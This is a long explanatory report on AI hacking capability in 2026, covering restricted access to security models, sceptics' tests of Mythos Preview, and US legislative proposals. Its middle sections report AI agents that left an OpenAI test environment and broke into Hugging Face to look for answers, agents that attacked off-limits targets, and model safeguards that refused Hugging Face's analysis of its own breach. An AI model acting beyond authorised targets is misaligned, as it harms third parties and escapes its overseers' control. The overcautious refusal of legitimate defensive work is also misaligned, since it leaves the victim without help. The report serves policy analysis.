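OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Blue figure is low because that tier removes the filters around the model but not its trained tendency to refuse. Blue could therefore help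 a good deal with routine defence while making almost no difference to these requests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, on 5 November. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that OpenAI rated it Critical and at first offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, programmers' requests had to come from approved networks. OpenAI said the model outperformed Astra on most security tasks, though the outside testing company Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. The release brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position on Mythos Preview, because OpenAI was now restricting what it described as its most capable security model rather than just a more permissive version of one it already sold.

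Access had also narrowed for individuals. In April, researchers could ask for the highest tier, and in August OpenAI still described Daybreak Red as open to approved individuals. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. They needed a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a device that stops a thief from logging in with a stolen password. According to OpenAI's help page, the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept their standard safeguards under Blue. Independent researchers could therefore get fewer refusals only on older models, despite OpenAI's aim of making these tools as widely available as possible.

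### The two policies side by side

Both companies restricted access to their most permissive models in April, but they disagreed about how many defenders should have access and how to choose them. Anthropic has since moved towards tiered access too. In October it merged Project Glasswing with its existing scheme for checking security professionals, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

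| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the most permissive model | April: vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. November: selected businesses | April: about fifty chosen organisations. October: those organisations and others that test the defences of critical infrastructure |
| How the company checks them | Proof of identity, then a review by OpenAI | April: Anthropic chose them. October: they apply, and the US government helps vet newcomers to the top tier |
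| What the public gets | The main general models, with safeguards | April: earlier models. October: newer models that block most security work |
| What the company can see | Users' requests, with limits on uses that leave no record | What partners share about their findings, where they can |

Anthropic's top tier covers organisations that test safeguards in systems such as power grids, air traffic and transfers between banks, according to Jeong (2026) in the South Korean news site iNews24. Two lower tiers serve ordinary defence and simulated attacks. Two days after announcing the tiers, Anthropic (2026) introduced a free scanning service for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to the defenders of power, water and transport systems. Anthropic was now offering direct help to the kind of organisation that OpenAI had said would be left out if access were limited to a small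 circle of partners.

### Intent, maintainers and clarity

The most obvious weakness of OpenAI's policy is that a passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do. A verified employee can misuse a tool, and a criminal can take over an honest customer's account. OpenAI replies that the identity check is only one safeguard. It also asks for legal assurances, monitors use and compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. It can then limit a user's requests, move the user to a lower tier or withdraw access. The hardware keys make accounts harder to steal.

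These measures should deter people who fear being identified, but most of them work only after a request. A user who obtains a working exploit on Monday and loses access on Tuesday can still use the exploit. Proof of identity also doesn't establish that the user has permission to test a particular system. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission. The approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber control where a request comes from, but they don't establish either of these things.

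Identity checks also don't stop the model itself from attacking targets that its user never authorised. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it by surrounding a hard task with easy targets that were off limits. Riley reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, which fell to zero when OpenAI added safety instructions. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test itself.

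Vetting also favours organisations that have the resources for it. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomed the head start for defenders but warned that restricted access leaves out the independent maintainers of open-source software on which large companies depend. OpenAI has partly addressed this. By April it had offered free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects. It also provides Codex Security, but only to maintainers it selects. The tool saves them some work by checking its own findings and proposing patches for a person to review.

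OpenAI has a commercial reason to favour broad access too. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that the company sees security as an important way to increase sales to businesses. The research firm Gartner expected spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside evidence for the company's figures, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

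Some readers could not tell how the policy differed from Anthropic's. The programmer Simon Willison called the April announcement "difficult to follow" on his blog. He pointed out that the best tools required a separate application on top of the self-service identity check, and said this did not feel very different from Project Glasswing. OpenAI does not seem to have answered him directly, but its May post included a table of the three levels with sample requests. By the end of November, the help page had a larger table, and OpenAI explained in a footnote that Daybreak Blue users could get fewer refusals from Astra if their employer had approval for Daybreak Red.

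## The case that the danger was overstated

Many security specialists thought the April warnings overstated the danger, although few denied that AI models were getting better at hacking. Some argued that older and much cheaper models could already find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The lead developer of one heavily checked program reported that Mythos Preview had found almost nothing in it. Others said that Anthropic stood to gain from the alarm, or that ordinary security measures still worked against AI-driven attacks. These claims rest on different evidence, so some may be right and others wrong.

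### Small models and the showcased flaws

The best-known test came from AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Stanislav Fort, its founder and chief scientist, described the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE extracted the function, a short block of code, that contained each of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws from Anthropic's announcement. It gave each function, with some background on what the code does, to eight small or cheap models, most of which anyone can download. The models could not run any code.

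All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than 1% of the price of Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it completely and another came close. But a model that had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concluded that no single model is best at security work and that most of the value lies in the system built around the model.

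AISLE sells such a system. In a later post, *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort cited a Berkeley scoreboard that put the company ahead of every leading AI lab in three of eight categories. AISLE published the models' full answers, so readers can check the April results, but the design of the test favoured AISLE's conclusion.

Recognising a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it in a whole project, because whoever selects the function has already done most of the search. The question also suggests to the model that something is wrong, and for OpenBSD the prompt even hinted at the kind of arithmetic behind the flaw. A model could pass this test by calling everything vulnerable. Chase Brower, who had read the post, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested seven models on the repaired code, and the models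 wrongly called it vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, so a false alarm on one file in a hundred would mean sorting through about 350 false reports to find a real flaw.

Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, made the search harder in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the flaw without hints. In 80 attempts, no model gave a complete and correct answer, and the models put the right function first only three times. They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Even the harder version helped the models, since Semgrep had already picked the right file.

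However, the results depend heavily on how people set up the search. Vidoc Security got Opus 4.6 to reproduce both flaws for less than $30 per file scanned, though neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw.

AISLE then answered the main objection to its first test by scanning the whole core of FreeBSD, as Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A simple program had GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, summarise every file, look for flaws and then recheck its findings over several rounds. Hundreds of findings remained, many of them wrong. AISLE's staff used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 that the program had rated with the most confidence. Some were real, including one bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed, and the project's security team began investigating another that seemed to be about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend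 cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time. Fort acknowledged that the program would probably miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's full system had found elsewhere.

This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics. It suggests that withholding Mythos Preview could not keep attackers from finding serious flaws, because they would find at least a few with a cheap model and some patience. Semgrep's later benchmark, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, also supports them. It tested for a common website flaw that lets one user open another user's records, and Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. Semgrep cautioned that it had graded Mythos by a different method, and that the product it tested was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

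But an attacker also needs an exploit, and there is much less evidence that cheap models can build one. AISLE asked its models to describe how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but nobody built or ran an exploit. None of the answers included the step that had made Mythos Preview's exploit work. Fort conceded that building exploits may depend more on the most advanced models, but replied that defenders seldom need to build them. That is a fair defence of cheap scanning tools, but Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview was about attackers. Semgrep, in *Mythos: Bad Takes, Facts, and Fear*, also said the model's biggest advance was in building exploits.

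The two skills also help each other. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI suggested that this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

Some sceptics thought the gain was simply steady progress. The writer Cal Newport noted in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. He called this solid but incremental. The gain looks more impressive when measured by failures, because Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

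### The curl result

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars, televisions and servers all contain it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access never arrived. Instead, someone who already had the model scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report. Stenberg published the outcome in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

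The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one of them and rated it low severity. Three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg had expected a much longer list of vulnerabilities. He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", and he saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier AI tools.

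curl was an unusually hard test. In the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was searching through what those tools had left behind. Most software has had no such treatment, and Stenberg expected that any project that had never used AI scanners would find a huge number of flaws with Mythos Preview or with many of its rivals.

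The scan probably missed several real flaws in curl, though. Later that month, with half of the release cycle still to go, Stenberg's team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release, a record for the project. Those reports came from many researchers using many tools, so comparing them with a single scan isn't entirely fair.

In the curl scan, copies of the model read the code and checked each suspected flaw by reading the code again, whereas Anthropic had the model run the program to see whether a flaw was real. That difference may explain some of the false positives. It also means the curl result is no evidence about the model's skill at building exploits.

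In Firefox, by contrast, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, as the security researcher Bruce Schneier noted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026). Like curl, Firefox had already been checked with AI tools, and Opus 4.6 had found 112 flaws in it. A browser is far larger and more complicated than curl, so there are more places where flaws can go unnoticed.

Neither project resembles the equipment in a water plant. Schneier and David Lie argued in an April essay on Schneier on Security that language models do best on software like the code they learned from, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They expected Mythos Preview to do worst on industrial control systems, medical devices and old embedded equipment. But an attacker who knows such equipment well could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

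Stenberg did not think AI hacking was harmless. He wrote that "all modern AI models are good at this now", and that projects that don't use them give attackers time to do so. In late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and most were good. He was spending nearly all his working time on them and worried about his colleagues. But every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been of low or medium severity. Another AI project, OSS-Scanner, later examined the code, and in *curl on OSS-Scanner* Stenberg called the severity of its findings trivial.

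### The commercial motive

Schneier argued most forcefully that Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. Six days after the announcement, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), he called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said it had worked because reporters repeated the company's claims uncritically. In May he added that Mythos Preview was very expensive to run and that Anthropic didn't seem to have the resources for a general release. On this view, the company presented its lack of resources as an act of responsibility, and it could raise its valuation by hinting at abilities it did not have to prove. In an interview published as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), he said the evidence so far did not show a step change.

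A company has an incentive to call its product too dangerous to sell, because doing so also advertises how powerful the product is. Anthropic also charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, which supports the argument about cost. But if a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle to a public release in April, Anthropic had overcome it by June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

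A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for outside evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. In the same April post, Schneier himself wrote that the new models build effective exploits without human help, and that those who were panicking were "correct about the problem". He expected the next few years to be more dangerous and thought that defenders would eventually come out ahead. He mainly disputed the idea that one company's model had created the problem.

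Anthropic's critics had commercial interests as well. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc are all security companies, and a customer who believes that only a restricted model can find serious flaws has less reason to buy from them. Government testers are a better guide. In late April, the UK AISI found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That finding supports Schneier's view that Anthropic's model was not unique, but it also makes it hard to believe that the company had made up the model's hacking ability for publicity.

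### Ordinary security measures

An intruder who exploits a flaw in one machine usually still has to find passwords or keys, use them to reach other machines, and copy data out without anyone noticing. Access controls limit what each account can reach, logs let staff or software spot unusual behaviour, and prompt patching closes known flaws before an intruder can exploit them. These measures work the same way whether a person or a model carries out the attack.

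Anthropic's own tests partly support this argument. Mythos Preview found remote flaws in Linux but could not exploit them because of the system's layers of defence. Government advice also changed little. In June, the Five Eyes security agencies warned about AI models that can hack on their own, but Schneier observed in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (2026) that they recommended "pretty much the standard advice", with new urgency.

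In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reported that several experienced practitioners defended this view in September, after AI agents had broken out of tests in a series of incidents. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but rejected the argument that AI will be able to hack everything, can therefore control everything, and will therefore kill everyone. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said that companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, dismissed the fear that a leading model could copy itself across the internet, because such models need specialised machines that exist only in data centres.

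Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, stay in place or escape the police.

These arguments are convincing against the most extreme predictions, but weaker against criminals who use AI for ordinary break-ins. Hartman's controls apply to agents that a responsible company runs, and a criminal with a downloaded model will not limit its permissions. The victim's own defences still help, but they have to work faster. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, told Axios for *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that organisations should ask whether they could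 spot an AI inside their network and shut it down quickly. This is ordinary monitoring, but at a speed that many organisations can't manage. Patching is also limited because, as Schneier pointed out in May, many systems can't be patched and many others never are.

### After the July break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face tested several of these claims. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters for a hacking test, and the models left the test environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), they took thousands of actions there over several days without human direction.

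After the break-in at Hugging Face, it was much harder to dismiss the warnings as mainly marketing. The models had combined several techniques against a real company that had not agreed to be a target. The break-in also weakened any claim that normal defences would stop such an attack in time. Still, the remedies were familiar. Hugging Face replaced the affected passwords and keys, tightened its access controls and improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The practitioners seem to have been right about which measures help, but even a technology company needed to strengthen its own.

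The break-in did not affect the curl result, which concerned finding flaws in one well-maintained program. It did strengthen the claim that the danger went beyond Anthropic, because the models involved belonged to OpenAI. Schneier went further in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), where he argued that many models could have done the same with good software around them and cited AISLE's work as support. AISLE's tests do not support so broad a claim, because the models in them found flaws but never broke into a network.

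By then Schneier was calling AI cyberattacks "the new normal", yet he was even more opposed to restricting the models than before, partly because the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had blocked Hugging Face when it tried to use them to analyse the attack it had suffered. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.

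## What lawmakers want from AI companies

Members of Congress already disagreed about what they wanted from AI companies when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed committee staff in April, and the July break-in at Hugging Face sharpened that disagreement. Some members, including the Republicans who lead the House Homeland Security Committee, mainly want the government to work with American AI companies to stay ahead of China. Others, mostly Democrats, want laws that make the companies test their models, report incidents and allow independent evaluations. A third group, mostly Republicans, wants prosecutors and regulators to use existing laws before Congress writes new ones. Many members hold more than one of these views, and several AI bills have sponsors from both parties.

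### Partnership against China

Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, spoke of partnership with industry after the April briefings. Andy Ogles, who chairs its cyber subcommittee, argued for partnership at more length when he opened a public hearing on 4 June (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Ogles asked his audience to imagine Chinese state hackers, already inside American power and water systems, with a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than any human team. He wanted the government to learn about such models early, and said it "cannot be the last to understand what they can do".

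Ogles was also worried about trade. Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are cheap and good enough for most purposes, so developers around the world may come to depend on them. Ogles wanted a national strategy to produce competitive American models. In April, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, had opened a joint investigation into the risks of Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

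Ogles did not reject regulation, but he asked the witnesses how Congress could protect the public without slowing the country in an "arms race" with China. One witness, Chris Meserole, said foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match American models and now took about four to six months. By that estimate, a rule that delayed American releases by six months could eliminate the lead. But Meserole also thought foreign developers had narrowed the gap with the help of distillation, the copying that the White House memo had condemned in April, so slower releases might also protect part of the lead.

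### The June hearing

Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the subcommittee that Google had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Like Anthropic's researchers, she expected AI to help attackers most at first and defenders most in the long run. She asked for federal grants to help the people who defend water and electricity systems. She also said AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly.

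Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. He argued that the new models' abilities should not have surprised anyone. He noted in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on a well-known programming test by early 2026. The leading generally available models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview reached 93%. He thought officials needed to hear more from the companies. He said he would not advocate specific policies, but he advised Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones. Those channels are largely voluntary, and the forum's member companies already use them.

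Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who runs the security company Corridor, said that the new models were more than hype, but that attackers were still exploiting familiar kinds of flaw, including one that researchers first described in 1972. Developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed to them, so he thought the country could not "patch our way out of this". He wanted software makers to rewrite important code in programming languages that prevent memory errors, and Congress to fund a multi-billion-dollar programme to do the same for open-source software. He also warned that AI was adding new flaws, and said that Corridor, which sells security tools for AI-written code, had found a vulnerability in 13% of the AI-written code changes it had examined.

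Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was more worried about the government. An agency that gets a powerful model early can use it to find a software flaw and keep it secret for spying, which leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. He said the NSA had done this with EternalBlue, which foreign states and others later used in attacks. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing AI models, but Guariglia said the order did nothing to prevent such hoarding. He also feared that the administration would give the best defensive tools to companies it favoured.

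Ogles repeatedly brought up CISA, which the order told to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get AI security tools. He said his subcommittee would watch how well CISA turned early access to models into practical guidance and repairs. He then asked how this could work for organisations that lacked basics such as timely patching, a list of their equipment and enough staff. Joyce repeated her call for grants. Cable said that fixing many of these weaknesses didn't require a frontier model, and that the companies selling the faulty products should do more.

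Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked how a water district could keep up with a list of thousands of AI findings. Cable answered that software makers should build safer products and that small defenders needed AI tools to detect attacks. Safer products will help a utility when it next buys equipment, which may be many years away.

Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who would be responsible if an AI system guarding a city's water supply wrongly shut off access and caused a failure. Guariglia said he didn't know who would be responsible under current law.

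### The case for binding duties

Ramirez wanted Congress to write rules with real consequences and to make companies prove that their systems are safe before release. She said Congress should leave state laws alone until then. New York and California already required AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents, and the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring outside audits.

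More Democrats took this position after the July break-in. In August, 51 of them wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. A House panel also asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026).

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September. They acknowledged the companies had made progress with voluntary agreements, but said such agreements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set the standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to stay free to go further.

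Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, criticized the companies' own security. He said at a hearing on 2 December that a company that builds models capable of these break-ins must also secure the systems it runs them on, and cannot claim that its models are "simply too strong or unpredictable to control". Johnson (2026) covered the hearing in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. Frost's demand closely fits the July break-in, because the agents got out of a test that OpenAI was running. A law that required only more testing would not have prevented the break-in and would lead to more tests of the same kind.

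### The case for using existing law

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held the December hearing, titled *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, noted that the country already had laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones". He also doubted that Congress could keep up, since the technology may change completely in the two or three years it takes to develop a rule.

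Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the non-profit Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a more detailed case for the same approach. He traced the incidents to human decisions, though news reports had described the agents as going "rogue". "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives," he said, and the law can require them to do so with reasonable care. He wanted the FTC to use its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate how AI companies protect their systems.

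Chilson said there could be a new, clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks if existing law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. In June, Ramirez had put enforcing existing laws first on her list. So Chilson and the Democrats agree that the companies are responsible for what their agents do. They disagree about whether Congress should spell out the companies' duties now or wait until regulators and courts have shown that current law falls short.

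An existing law could produce more reports. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed to a 2022 act on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which CISA has yet to put fully into effect. Until it does, he said, the government will see attacks on private companies only through a "soda straw". But the act mainly covers organisations that suffer attacks, so a power company would have to report an attack, while the developer of the AI model used in it might not.

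### Intent and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Burlison cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can charge a criminal who sends an AI agent to break into a bank, because the criminal intended the break-in. The law is much harder to apply to the July incident, as Johnson (2026) explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly or intentionally gained access without authorisation. Under Justice Department guidance, they must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time of the facts that made the access unauthorised. The agents can't be defendants, and although OpenAI had set them a hacking exercise, nobody at the company told them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

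Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment, complete with a confession. His comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but also why a prosecution would be difficult, since an employee would have the human intent that is missing from the actual case. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not consider a charge under current law.

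Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed. He argued that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known this was possible, and that after several incidents, a company that lets it happen again is acting at least "knowingly".

Kajunju's point about blame is strong, but it may not satisfy the Act. A car maker can know that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes without intending any of them. Similarly, an AI company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside a particular stranger's computer today. Knowledge of a general risk matters more in a negligence case, where the question is whether the company took reasonable precautions. Repeated incidents would therefore help Chilson's approach more than a prosecution for hacking.

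Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has suggested amending the Act to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack. Bailey was unsure this would help, because such laws are meant to apply to all technologies. Congress would also have to decide whether to punish a developer who had taken every sensible precaution. Existing law covers criminals who use AI, and the FTC may be able to deal with careless companies. But the main hacking statute probably doesn't cover a break-in that no person intended, which is at least one answer to Burlison's question about gaps in current law.

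### Agreement across party lines

Some of the toughest proposals come from Republicans or are bipartisan. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Two months earlier, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security, which Garbarino's committee oversees, order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

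Members of both parties also support voluntary partnerships. In July, Lieu and Moran, together with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a bill to help AI companies share information about threats (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). All four were also backing mandatory rules that week.

Concern about China is just as bipartisan, especially over the advanced chips needed to train and run AI models. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, a Republican representative, accused him of wilful blindness, and that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, challenged his account of how Nvidia had counted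 the chips. Many Democrats want to protect the American lead as much as Ogles does. They see limits on chip exports as a way to do it, and don't accept that the lead depends on leaving AI companies unregulated.

### Four proposals

The first of the four main proposals, the Great American AI Act, came about partly because of Mythos Preview. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws. He persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the announcement of the model's hacking ability had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They published a draft on 4 June, the day of the subcommittee's hearing. The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

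| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D). Revised: Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| What companies must do | Large developers plan for risks, undergo audits and report serious incidents | July: publish safety information and report incidents; larger developers also undergo audits, and the largest hire a licensed outside verifier | Get approval for advanced models, with independent bodies checking them | Admit government evaluators, meet government safety standards and report incidents |
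| Before or after release | Plans before; incident reports after | Both | Before | Before release or use inside the company; incident reports after |
| Who is in charge | CAISI receives reports and writes voluntary standards | Commerce Department; in July's version, federal and state attorneys general seek penalties | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| State laws | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | July: overrides similar state rules. Revised: keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |
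| Status in December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced 23 July; revised version since put forward | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The June draft ran to 269 pages and also covered subjects such as jobs and research. It would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte said the new bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

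The July version imposed more duties on bigger companies, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model by its release. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in such spending would also have to let a licensed outside organisation assess them continuously. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

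The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, which companies would have to report. The damage was far below the bill's threshold for catastrophe, so officials could have stopped the model only if they expected much greater harm to follow.

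Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license to release a model. Approval before release would come too late to prevent damage like that done by the July agents, which happened during a company's own testing. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that harm others. That liability would cover much of what the hacking law misses, since a victim would not have to show that anyone meant the agent to break in. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

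Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, and in December it was the only one of the newer three with sponsors from both parties. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that it gave companies clear rules and "an outside set of eyes to check their work". The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but most provisions would take effect only after 18 months, so Burlison's objection about slow rules partly applies even to the most ambitious bill.

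### What changes in January 2027

None of the four proposals had become law by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

When Democrats take control of the House in January, they will be able to schedule hearings, issue subpoenas and choose which bills the committees consider. The 51 Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August could only ask for hearings. Members at the December hearing promised new rules and investigations of the AI companies. Garbarino and Ogles will lose their chairs, and the subcommittee is likely to focus more on what Ramirez asked for in June, though CISA and small utilities will need attention whichever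 party is in charge.

Democrats will control the Senate too, but Republican sponsors will still matter because most bills there need 60 votes and President Trump can veto anything that passes. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined her revised FRONTIER Act. He had wanted a single national standard, and the revised bill lets states go further, so she may have to choose between his support and the state laws that many in her party want to keep.

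## How large the jump in hacking ability was

The case for acting quickly is stronger if Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in hacking ability than if it continued steady progress. Anthropic's tests suggested a jump, while its critics cited curl and what cheap models could do. Several outside groups also measured the model, and their results partly answer the question.

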